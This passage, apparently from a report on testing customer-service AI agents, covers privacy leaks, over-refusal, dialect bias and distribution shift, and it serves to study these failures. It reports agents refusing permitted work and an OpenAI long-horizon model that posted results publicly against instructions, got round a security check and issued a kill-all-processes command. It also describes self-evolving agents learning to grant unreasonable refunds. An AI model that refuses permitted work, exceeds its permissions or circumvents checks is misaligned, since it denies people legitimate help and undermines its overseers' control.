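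These results do not show that protecting privacy must reduce usefulness, since all 12 combinations, including those that leaked least, completed at least 93.8 per cent of the tasks. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports improvements in both after adding a strict privacy instruction to the prompts of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, each tested on 117 scenarios. Among tasks that the agents did not refuse, leaks fell from 51.7 to 19.0 per cent, while the usefulness score rose from 63.2 to 78.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 had refused many tasks without the instruction, and a clear rule may have made it more willing to act. In PrivacyLens, a privacy instruction reduced GPT-4's leaks only from 26.4 to 24.5 per cent, so newer models may follow such instructions better.

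Nissenbaum would not find the gain surprising. If privacy means the proper flow of information, sending the courier an address involves no loss of privacy. People who talk of trading privacy for utility usually assume that privacy means secrecy. No correct decision requires such a trade, but agents sometimes share too much and sometimes too little, and training that reduces one kind of mistake can increase the other. When Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that weighted restricted items four times as much as required ones, instead of a quarter as much, the leakage rate on PrivacyLens fell from 38.5 to 32.3 per cent and helpfulness fell from 2.12 to 2.01. In *It Takes Two*, a reward-trained model updating a patient's contact details with a doctor's office treated the address as optional and left it out. Self-distillation reduced the share of answers with every required item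 in four of the seven models, in one case from 68.5 to 58.6 per cent, although it raised the share in Llama-3.1-8B from 52.6 to 81.1 per cent.

The shop can catch both kinds of mistake by listing, for each test, the facts that must reach the recipient and the facts that must not, and passing only answers that satisfy both lists. By that standard, the best of the trained models in the two studies got 73.4 per cent of its answers right on test cases that resembled its training data.

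## Over-caution and unequal treatment

An agent that refuses every request gets full marks on a test suite that contains only forbidden requests. The agent also refuses every request that the rules allow, but this over-refusal does not affect its score.

An optimiser usually makes an agent over-cautious in small steps. Suppose the shop's agent changes a password for an impostor, and the engineer adds "If in doubt, decline" to the prompt. The agent now passes the impostor test but turns away some honest customers. None of the tests includes an honest customer, so the engineer keeps the line and will probably keep the next one like it.

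### How much doubt justifies a refusal

Some needless refusals are worth accepting. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that a request would break a rule. Set the cost of a needless refusal at 1 and the cost of a violation at $\lambda$, which plays much the same part here as in the penalised objective. If the agent acts, the expected cost is $\lambda p$. If it refuses, the expected cost is $1-p$, because the refusal was needless whenever the request was allowed. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

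$$\lambda p > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 99$ the threshold is 1 per cent. A shop that considers one violation as bad as 99 needless refusals should turn away 100 callers if it expects more than one of them to be an impostor. That may be sensible when the callers want to change the address on an account but excessive when they want to cancel a £5 order, so $\lambda$ should depend on the action.

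On a suite of forbidden requests, a needless refusal costs 0 instead of 1, and the best threshold falls to zero.

A developer can reduce needless refusals by raising the threshold for refusing, but this lets more violations through. Improving the agent's estimates, so that it can better distinguish honest customers from impostors, can reduce both needless refusals and violations. Refusals can fall in either case, so the developer also has to measure violations to tell the two apart.

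### Refusing because of a word

Research on over-refusal began with chatbots. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless prompts with similar-looking harmful ones. They attributed needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", which *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) explains as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning. According to *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), a larger benchmark, OR-Bench, then showed over-refusal across 80,000 prompts and 32 models.

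*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 21 open-weight models. These are five of its results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

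Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. Across all 21 models the two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.03$), so a high refusal rate is not evidence of safety. Xiao, however, reports that OR-Bench itself found a strong link between safety and over-refusal. Both findings may be right. If models are about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, they differ mainly in how readily they refuse, so one rate rises as the other falls. Including models as poor at the task as Airavata would hide that pattern.

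Researchers designed the prompts in these benchmarks to look suspicious. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real prompts, all legitimate, from students who defended computer systems against professional attackers in a supervised competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all old models now, refused or gave help too vague to use in 12.2 per cent of cases. The rate was 30.5 per cent for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 per cent for the rest. The two sets of prompts came from different tasks, so the words may not account for the whole difference.

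Campbell and colleagues also measured how well features of a prompt predicted refusal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Alarming words and claims of authority together scored only 0.57, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.83. Models seem to react to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which is harder to fix than a reaction to specific words.

Models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that said the work was authorised and 11.6 per cent of those that did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim and tried again, the refusal rate for those prompts fell to 13.7 per cent. They seem to have reworded only the prompts that models had refused, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without any change, so part of the fall may be luck. Distrusting the claim makes some sense if impostors say "I'm authorised" more often than honest people do, because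 hearing it should then raise the estimate of risk. The shop's agent should check the account record, which lists the people a customer has authorised, and give little weight to the claim either way.

### Agents that turn customers away

The closest published case to the shop's is a demonstration bank-support agent in Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*. Some callers pressed it for access by claiming authority they hadn't proved. Developers compared the original agent with two repairs, a stricter prompt and a classifier that screened requests, on the same 120 generated cases. Both repairs cut forbidden behaviour to zero. But the agent with the stricter prompt failed on 47 per cent of the behaviour it should have preserved, for instance by refusing authorised customers. The classifier version failed on 27 per cent, which is still high but the same as the original agent. Tests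 of forbidden requests alone would not have shown this difference between the repairs. The cases were synthetic, and Microsoft publishes the software behind the classifier version.

The same agent also gave out some records marked as sensitive without checking authorisation. A program could read the mark, so a rule in code cut these violations from 8 per cent to zero without reducing permitted behaviour. A stricter prompt only cut them to 6 per cent. When the harness can look up the fact that decides a case, the agent doesn't have to estimate it, so the threshold doesn't matter.

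Refusals can also lead to more refusals later in a session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open-weight models a conversation history in which the agent had already refused up to 20 harmful requests. They then gave the models ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, and counted the refusals.

| Model | No earlier refusals | After 3 | After 20 |
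|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 8.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 5.9% |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7% | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Few customers make 20 harmful requests in a row, and the two larger mixture models at the bottom of the table hardly changed. But a customer could plausibly be refused three times after failing the shop's identity check, then give up and ask how to return a kettle. A test suite that starts every test in a new conversation doesn't cover this case.

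Outsiders can also exploit excessive caution. Xiao found that a false warning planted in a document can stop an agent from doing legitimate work.

### Questions and confirmations

An agent in doubt can also ask whether a request is allowed. Suppose each question incurs a penalty $c$ and always gets a correct answer. Asking is the best choice when $c$ is smaller than both $\lambda p$ and $1-p$. With $\lambda = 99$ and $c = 0.1$, the agent should act when $p$ is below about 0.1 per cent, refuse when it is above 90 per cent and ask in between. If the suite does not penalise questions, an agent that asks every time gets the best score.

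The questions agents actually ask often reveal little. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out 74 tasks in a web browser for simulated users who described what they wanted in their own words. Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often when users rephrased the tasks, and requiring it to ask a question did not restore its success rate.

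A moderate number of questions helps. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) varied the number of questions allowed in airline and retail tasks. Average success rose from about 15 per cent when no questions were allowed to over 21 per cent with a moderate allowance, then levelled off or fell as the allowance grew. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 per cent of its sessions and succeeded in 3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent and succeeded in 11 per cent. Many other differences between the models could explain the gap in success. A test suite can still penalise bad questions. The grading scheme in *LHAW* (2026) flags an agent that repeats a question, asks for something the task already states, or asks three or more questions for little improvement.

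People also become less careful as they answer more confirmation requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and swapped one ordinary request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 per cent. The decline is still a warning for the shop. If its agent sends a manager every £8 refund, the manager will get used to clicking "approve", and the rule about refunds above £100 will be much less effective.

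Clarifying questions can similarly make customers less alert to errors. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 people received answers from a language model, some of which contained planted errors. People who were first asked clarifying questions noticed the error in 40 per cent of the faulty answers, against 50 per cent for the others. They also agreed with the faulty passage more often, 66 against 57 per cent of the time. Presumably an answer looks more trustworthy when it follows a careful question.

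### One threshold, unequal estimates

The shop can apply the same threshold to everybody and still treat customers unequally, because the threshold applies to an estimate of risk. In an invented example, the threshold is 1 per cent and writing in a dialect doubles the agent's estimate. Two groups of 1,000 honest customers make the same requests, one in standard English and the other in the dialect.

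| Estimated risk in standard English | Customers in each group | Refused, standard English | Refused, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5% | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| above 1% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 100 (10%) |

Dialect speakers are needlessly refused five times as often as other customers. If they make up a tenth of the shop's customers, the overall rate of needless refusal is 2.8 per cent, which would probably not raise concern.

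With the opposite bias, the agent would turn away fewer dialect speakers but give less protection to anyone whose account an impostor targeted. If the dialect halved the estimate, an impostor's message that would otherwise score 1.5 per cent would score 0.75 per cent and get through.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found that filters for image generators can overestimate or underestimate harm in prompts written in dialect. They had GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 prompts, some harmful and some harmless, into five English dialects, and a second model translated them back to check that the meaning had survived. A filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. It also caught more of the harmful prompts in both dialects, as one would expect if dialect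 raised every estimate of harm. Indian English made almost no difference to the false alarms, and Jamaican English reduced them to 8.0 per cent. OpenAI's moderation filter erred the other way, catching 30.0 per cent of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9 per cent in African American English and 25.4 per cent in Jamaican English.

The filters were reacting to features of the dialects, not just to unfamiliar spelling. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a numerical measure of similarity. The typos did not reproduce the effect.

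Using the same threshold for every group and adjusting it doesn't remove this sort of gap. *How AI Fails* (2025) compared a toxicity classifier's false alarm rates at every possible threshold, and the rate was higher for African American English at all but the extreme thresholds.

A filter's bias is also weak evidence about the model behind it. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías took 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics and collected more than 24,000 replies from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. In some conditions the user stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), and in others only the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Stating a Black identity raised refusals. Dialect lowered them almost to zero, but the replies were more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion. So dialect speakers got more answers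 and less protection from unpleasant content. The dialect instructions were much chattier than the standard one, and the study did not test a chatty version in standard English, so informality may account for part of the effect.

### The person who asks and the person asked about

Li and colleagues also varied who writes the request, but for whole tasks. Across nine models, agents completed 69 per cent of each task on average when they received the benchmark's original wording. When a simulated user wrote the request, the figure was 50 per cent for professional experts, 45 for busy managers, 41 for young adults and 40 for retired people with a secondary education. The agents mostly failed because they misunderstood, not because they refused, and the simulated users also differed in how much they said. In 11 per cent of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user asked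 it to, and the checker wrongly counted that as a mistake. But the ranking of models changed with the user. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored near the top on the original wording and seventh of nine for the retired users. An agent tuned on requests that engineers wrote may work less well for people who write differently.

Requests can also be about people other than the user. Refusing a harmful request protects the group it mentions, but refusing a harmless one denies the user help and makes the group a forbidden subject. An average refusal rate does not separate the two cases.

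Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied whether models protect some groups more than others. They wrote 800 templates for hateful requests and inserted each of 41 groups, which gave 32,800 prompts. Prompts from the same template differed only in the target. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B mostly refused more often when the target was transgender people, Jews, Muslims or Mexicans, and less often for men, Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists. GPT-4o's differences by gender were not statistically significant. When a request targeted people who belonged to both a more protected and a less protected group, the models tended to refuse about as often as they did for the more protected group alone.

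Al Hasan and Biswas also found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in the ToxiGen collection overall, but 16.3 per cent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those about Latinos. In one case, a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and the related Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might be discriminatory. A model that treats the word "Jewish" as a sign of danger will tend to refuse more requests of both kinds, antisemitic and harmless, so the extra protection and the extra refusals may well have the same cause.

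Some of the apparent inequality comes from the tests. Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of toxic prompts and 5 per cent of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60 per cent of the prompts about one group are toxic and 50 per cent of those about another, the model refuses 50 per cent of the first set and 42.5 per cent of the second without any bias. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix of prompts:

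$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refuse} \mid C) = \sum_{t} P(\text{refuse} \mid C, t)\,P(t)$$

Here $C$ is the group, $t$ is toxic or harmless, and $P(t)$ is the share of each type of prompt in the whole benchmark. They report the observed rate minus the adjusted one, which reached 1.16 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. These differences measure the distortion from the mix of prompts, not how equally the models treat groups. Their small size suggests that little of the inequality in the raw figures comes from that mix.

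Gaps in protection between groups were often tiny in absolute terms. Among the groups that Al Hasan and Biswas single out, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to between 0.04 per cent of toxic prompts (about Muslims) and 0.20 per cent (about women). The highest rate for any model and group was Airavata's 8.99 per cent for prompts about mental disability. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that disabled people get markedly weaker protection than prominent racial and religious groups. Their two judge models agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were unsafe, so the evidence on needless refusal is stronger than the evidence on protection.

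### Tests with two sides

The obvious way to improve a test suite of forbidden requests is to pair each one with a similar request that is allowed. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that disagree, and the agent should complete one and hold back on the other. It passes the pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero. An agent that ignores the detail and acts with probability $q$ passes with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25 per cent. An agent also fails the pair if it ends the allowed task with a question instead of the result.

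The best of 17 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs. On average, the models got 80.6 per cent of the allowed tasks right and 59.1 per cent of the tasks where they should have held back. So on well-meant requests with a hidden problem, most agents in the first half of 2026 did too much rather than too little. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back (79.0 per cent) than at acting (76.5 per cent). Its paired score of 59.4 per cent was almost the same as that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 90.5 per cent of the allowed tasks right and 65.4 per cent of the others. Developers need separate scores for acting and holding back as well as the paired score, because these two agents would need opposite corrections.

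The shop can write pairs like these from its own rules:

- a refund of £95 and one of £105 without a manager's approval;
- an address change for a customer who has passed the identity check, and for one who has failed it;
- a question about a wife's parcel from a husband she has named as a contact, and from one she hasn't.

The shop then needs separate results for each group of customers. If five of its 50 tests come from dialect speakers, an agent that needlessly refuses a tenth of such customers will pass all five 59 per cent of the time ($0.9^5$). Rewriting every test of an allowed request in the dialect makes the problem far more likely to show up, and each pair of versions then differs only in language. Native speakers should check the rewriting, since Haq and Saldías acknowledge that synthetic dialect may miss much of how people really write. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*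 (2026) offers a sound way to report the results. For each filter, it gives every identity group's flag rate with a margin of error and the ratio of that rate to a reference group's, and it corrects for the number of comparisons. The shop should report needless refusals and violations separately in this way.

### Training against needless refusal

A training reward can also cover allowed requests. OpenAI's rule-based reward for chatbots did this and kept compliance at 97 per cent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents in a system called MOSAIC. The agent plans, may write a safety check, and then acts or calls a refusal tool. In training, the model makes four attempts at each task. A language model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer, more appropriate one. Each attempt earns a point for every win and half a point for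 a tie. The training tasks include harmless ones, so a needless refusal can lose to an attempt that completes the task.

The table gives results on AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received the safety check without the training. The last column is calculated from the published figures, assuming that a refused task scores zero.

| Model | Harm score on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks refused | Score on all harmless tasks |
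|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0% → 19% | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0% → 24% | 0.68 → 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 0.44 → 0.61 |

For GPT-5, which did little harm to begin with, the safety check does not seem worth its drawbacks. Phi-4 had been refusing far too much, and training cut its needless refusals by more than half. But its harm score rose, and attacks that hid instructions in the user's prompt succeeded 28 per cent of the time instead of 19, so training seems mainly to have moved its threshold for refusing. Qwen2.5-7B halved its harm score and became more useful, which a change of threshold alone would not achieve. The same training therefore had different results depending on the model's starting point, and a developer would have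 to measure both harm and needless refusals again after each run.

Another approach changes the refusals that models learn from. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) aimed to cut false refusals by training small models on altered examples, some of which kept the reasons for refusing but dropped the refusal itself. Scores on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed.

The most direct evidence of unequal treatment comes from Kim and colleagues, who retrained a classifier of the same design as NSFW-T. The gap between dialects grew with the share of standard English in the training data, and training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed it. Equal amounts are hard to get because few people have collected safety examples in Chicano or Jamaican English, so the researchers also tried keeping the unbalanced data and drawing equally from every combination of dialect and label in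 each training step. This achieved most of the improvement, and a more elaborate method that concentrates on the worst-served group added little. The shop could do the same if it found and labelled a few hundred conversations with the customers it now refuses too often.

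## When conditions of use differ from the tests

A test suite can cover every rule and every kind of customer and still include only the conditions its author thought of. The conditions it omits fall under distribution shift, the last part of the shop's gap, $c-b$.

To see where it comes from, sort conversations into kinds. Let $p(x)$ be the share of kind $x$ in the tests and $q(x)$ its share in real use. Let $f(x)$ be the violation rate on that kind for the agent as the shop tested it, and $g(x)$ the rate for the agent as it now runs. Then

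$$c-b=\sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)f(x)\;+\;\sum_x q(x)\big(g(x)-f(x)\big)$$

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of cases. The second is the effect of changes to the agent or its tools, which can make the same conversation turn out differently. Suppose a fifth of the shop's real conversations are long, none of its test conversations are, and the agent breaks a rule in 28 per cent of long conversations and 8 per cent of short ones. The shop would estimate a rate of 8 per cent from its tests, but the rate in use is 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 8 = 12 per cent. If the suite had included some long conversations, the shop could have estimated the 28 per cent rate and weighted it correctly. Without any, $p(x)=0$ for long conversations, and adding more short tests would not help the shop estimate that rate.

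| Shift | Sum it affects | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | first | A dispute runs to 80 messages |
| Position in a session | first | A forbidden request follows ten ordinary ones |
| Changed tools | second | A supplier updates the refund software |
| Changes the agent makes itself | second | The agent saves notes on what earns good ratings |
| New model | second | The shop moves its old prompt to a newer model |
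| Later training | second | The shop trains the agent on its best sales chats |

Moving from chat to tools is another way that conditions of use can differ from the tests, and it showed many refusals to be superficial. The rules themselves can also change, which Rehan's TDAD tests for.

### Longer runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When the company made it available for limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed.

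In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's chat service. Instead it followed the contest's own instructions and posted them on the contest's public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, getting round a technical barrier to do so. OpenAI soon closed the public post, but other contestants had already copied the method. In another case the model got round a security check by steps that each looked acceptable on their own.

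According to OpenAI, earlier models gave up when they met such a barrier, while this one kept trying for an hour. So the earlier models had a clean record on this kind of task partly because they gave up. A test that counts only violations can't distinguish an agent that respects a limit from one that isn't persistent enough to get past it, and the difference appears only with a more persistent model.

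OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It wrote new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and found that improving on them also made the model safer in use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run instead of judging one action at a time, and that can pause the session and alert the user.
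- It made the runs easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no catch rates and concedes that a replay can't reproduce the original runs exactly. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. That is encouraging, but it comes from the developer and covers a short period of limited use.

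#### Rules that drop out of the summary

The harness is one reason agents forget instructions. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches that limit, most harnesses have the model summarise its work, then discard the history and continue from the summary. This is called context compaction. A rule that appeared only in the history is lost unless the summary includes it.

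In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule during a conversation, then some ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while the full history was in view. After one compaction of the history, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule had been stated, the models took the same action in 47 per cent of runs.

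Compliance fell mostly on rules specific to one organisation. Violations of these rose from 0 to 50 per cent, and violations of the rule most like the shop's refund limit, a ban on purchases above $100, rose by 43 percentage points. Violations of general norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, because models tend to follow these without being told. This is a problem for written rules, because developers write them to give the model instructions it would not otherwise have.

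To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke it in 60 per cent of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never broke it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern. The violation rate was 0 per cent when the summary kept the limits on the agents' authority and reached 87 per cent when it left them out. The higher figure comes from four domains that the study calls "high-yield", so it is probably near the top of the range.

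Chen's test was harsh in allowing only very short summaries. Raising the limit from 15 to 300 words cut violations from 28 to 7 per cent. Repeating the rule after each compaction brought violations back to zero and used only about 47 tokens, although Chen reports that simple versions of this still fail in some conditions. Compliance with rules in the system prompt, which many harnesses keep intact, did not decline.

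Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied much longer jobs, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores hardly changed whether compaction happened rarely or often. However, the summaries often left out the task's rules. The program-building task bans copying the original, using the internet and submitting unoriginal work. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules and the tenth about two, even though the harness had instructed the model to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7.

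They attribute the steady scores to files, because an agent that forgets what it has built can look at its own code, but the code does not record what it was told not to do. The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' instructions about what to build and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. In the developer's objective, compaction does not affect $U$ but puts $V$ at risk, so a team that watches only the task score will see nothing wrong.

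It is unclear whether the lost rules caused any violations in these long jobs. Cheating in the program-building runs began before the first summary, and Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down. Chen's causal evidence is much stronger, but it comes from short, artificial sessions.

The shop's three rules would be safe in the system prompt, but a customer's own instruction exists only in the chat and could be lost when the chat is summarised. If a woman writes at the start of a long dispute that nobody should send anything to her old address, the agent should save that instruction to her account record, where it can reread it after any summary.

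#### Long conversations without a summary

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight rules to follow in a simulated debugging session. Three required something, such as quoting an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 quoted the number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at the fifth turn to 33 per cent at the sixteenth. Three of the four models with rule-by-rule data showed this difference between the two kinds of rule, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, kept nearly every rule throughout. The amount of text in the conversation predicted failures, but the number of turns did not.

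Gamage chose trivial rules, such as a ban on bullet points, because a program can check them, and acknowledges that compliance with a ban on disclosing data may decay at a different rate. The result still suggests that if the shop's quality checks look for things the agent must include, such as a greeting and an order number, the agent may keep passing them after it stops following rules about what to leave out.

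Longer interactions or contexts do not change measured safety in a consistent direction. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), extending 180 scenarios from a maximum of four turns to ten raised the unsafe rate from 62.9 to 80.0 per cent for failures that build up over many steps, the category one would expect to be most likely to show a rise. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found that refusals shifted inconsistently as contexts grew, and that performance on both harmless and harmful tasks could fall by more than half at 100,000 tokens. An agent that fails at a harmful task because it has lost track of what it was doing lowers the measured violation rate without being any more careful.

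### Position in a session

Some shifts make an agent safer than it was in testing. Sun and colleagues, whose work on repeated refusals came up earlier, gave the same seven models 400 harmful requests, either as the first task of a session or after up to 20 ordinary ones. Every model was least safe when the harmful request came first. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 6 per cent of the requests when they came first and on 58 per cent after 20 ordinary tasks. For Gemma4-26B, the safest model, the figures were 83 and 92 per cent. Much of the gain came within the first five ordinary tasks.

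Sun and colleagues' finding that safety rises with session length seems to contradict Gamage's finding that it falls. The two studies probably measure different things. Sun and colleagues used requests that a model's own training should lead it to refuse, such as fraud or unauthorised access, and they think ordinary tool work puts the model more firmly into the role of a careful agent. Gamage used arbitrary rules that the model knew only from the conversation. The gap Chen found between general norms and company rules fits this explanation. If it is right, the shop's agent may become less willing to help with outright fraud as a session goes on, but also less reliable about the £100 limit.

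Sun and colleagues also replaced parts of the history to find the cause of the gain. When they kept the user's requests but replaced the agent's replies with random text, the gain persisted or grew in most models, so the requests mattered more than what the agent had done. But with random replies in the history, the models became worse at using their tools. Sun and colleagues recommend letting an agent complete five to ten real tasks before it meets users. The shop would have to build those tasks around invented customers, because the agent could later repeat anything in its history.

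Most safety benchmarks start every case in a new session. On this evidence, that is when models are worst at avoiding obvious harm and may be best at following local rules. All seven models were open-weight, so the leading commercial models may show a smaller gap or none.

### Tools that change

Suppliers rename fields, rewrite descriptions and add new tools after an agent goes into service. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) simulated such changes for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. An ordinary format check would have caught 20 of the 22 new failures on one set of tasks and all 45 on another. Rejecting these calls inconveniences the customer but doesn't break any rule.

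A call that remains valid but changes meaning is more dangerous. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to software. If a call to create a code repository omits the privacy setting, version 1.4 of GitHub's tool server makes the repository private, but version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the description for 1.4 can correctly omit the setting to create a private repository. If an engineer rolls the server back to 1.3 while the call waits for approval, the unchanged call publishes the code. In a test with a hosted model and an invented tool, all 12 calls that were waiting when the tool changed ran with the new meaning.

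Neither the model nor the person who approved the call made a mistake, and a grader that reads the call would pass it. In another pair of releases, only the tool's behaviour differed, so rereading its description would not have helped. Kim and Kang propose tying each approved call to the version of the tool that the agent saw. In a test on six waiting calls, their system blocked only the three whose meaning had changed. In the GitHub case, stating the privacy setting every time also worked and was simpler. The shop could require its agent to fill in every field that affects money or disclosure, and rerun its tests whenever a supplier releases a new version.

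#### Changes the agent makes itself

Some agents keep notes on past cases, write their own tools or reorganise their own steps, so they may drift away from the version that passed the tests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its experiences over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had adopted the rule of thumb that refunds earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. In this simulation, one highly rated refund was enough to cause the change, but the timing means little because the simulation used one older model and ten test questions.

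The same group wrote 40 cases by hand in which the stored experience favoured a shortcut that harmed the customer or the business. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of the cases, but never without the stored experience. Telling the agents to treat memories as reference material instead of rules lowered the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these figures show that memory can cause this behaviour but don't measure how often it will.

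Tools that agents write for themselves can fail in a similar way. In one example, an agent built a program to strip names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. It left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. The program still worked as designed, but privacy rules depend on the setting.

An outside optimiser can cause the same drift. When Shao and colleagues automatically optimised a coding agent's sequence of steps, the agent's refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new sequence looked harmless because it only generated three answers and chose the best, but for harmful requests the most detailed answer tended to win. The optimiser's score did not measure safety, so it did not penalise this.

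### A new model under an old prompt

Developers often replace the model and keep the prompt. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) tested how well optimised prompts work after such a change, using the task of sorting tangled group-chat messages into separate conversations. They tuned prompts for Qwen3.5-9B with the GEPA optimiser, then ran them unchanged on Gemma-4-12B.

The outcome depended on which part of the prompt the optimiser had changed. On Qwen, changing the layout of the chat messages improved accuracy under all four methods of sorting them. On Gemma, most of those same prompts did worse than the plain starting prompt. Tuning the written instructions gave less reliable gains on Qwen, but on Gemma every tuned set of instructions still beat the starting prompt. This suggests that instructions in ordinary language carry over better than a layout fitted to one model, although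 the evidence comes from only two models and one optimisation run per configuration.

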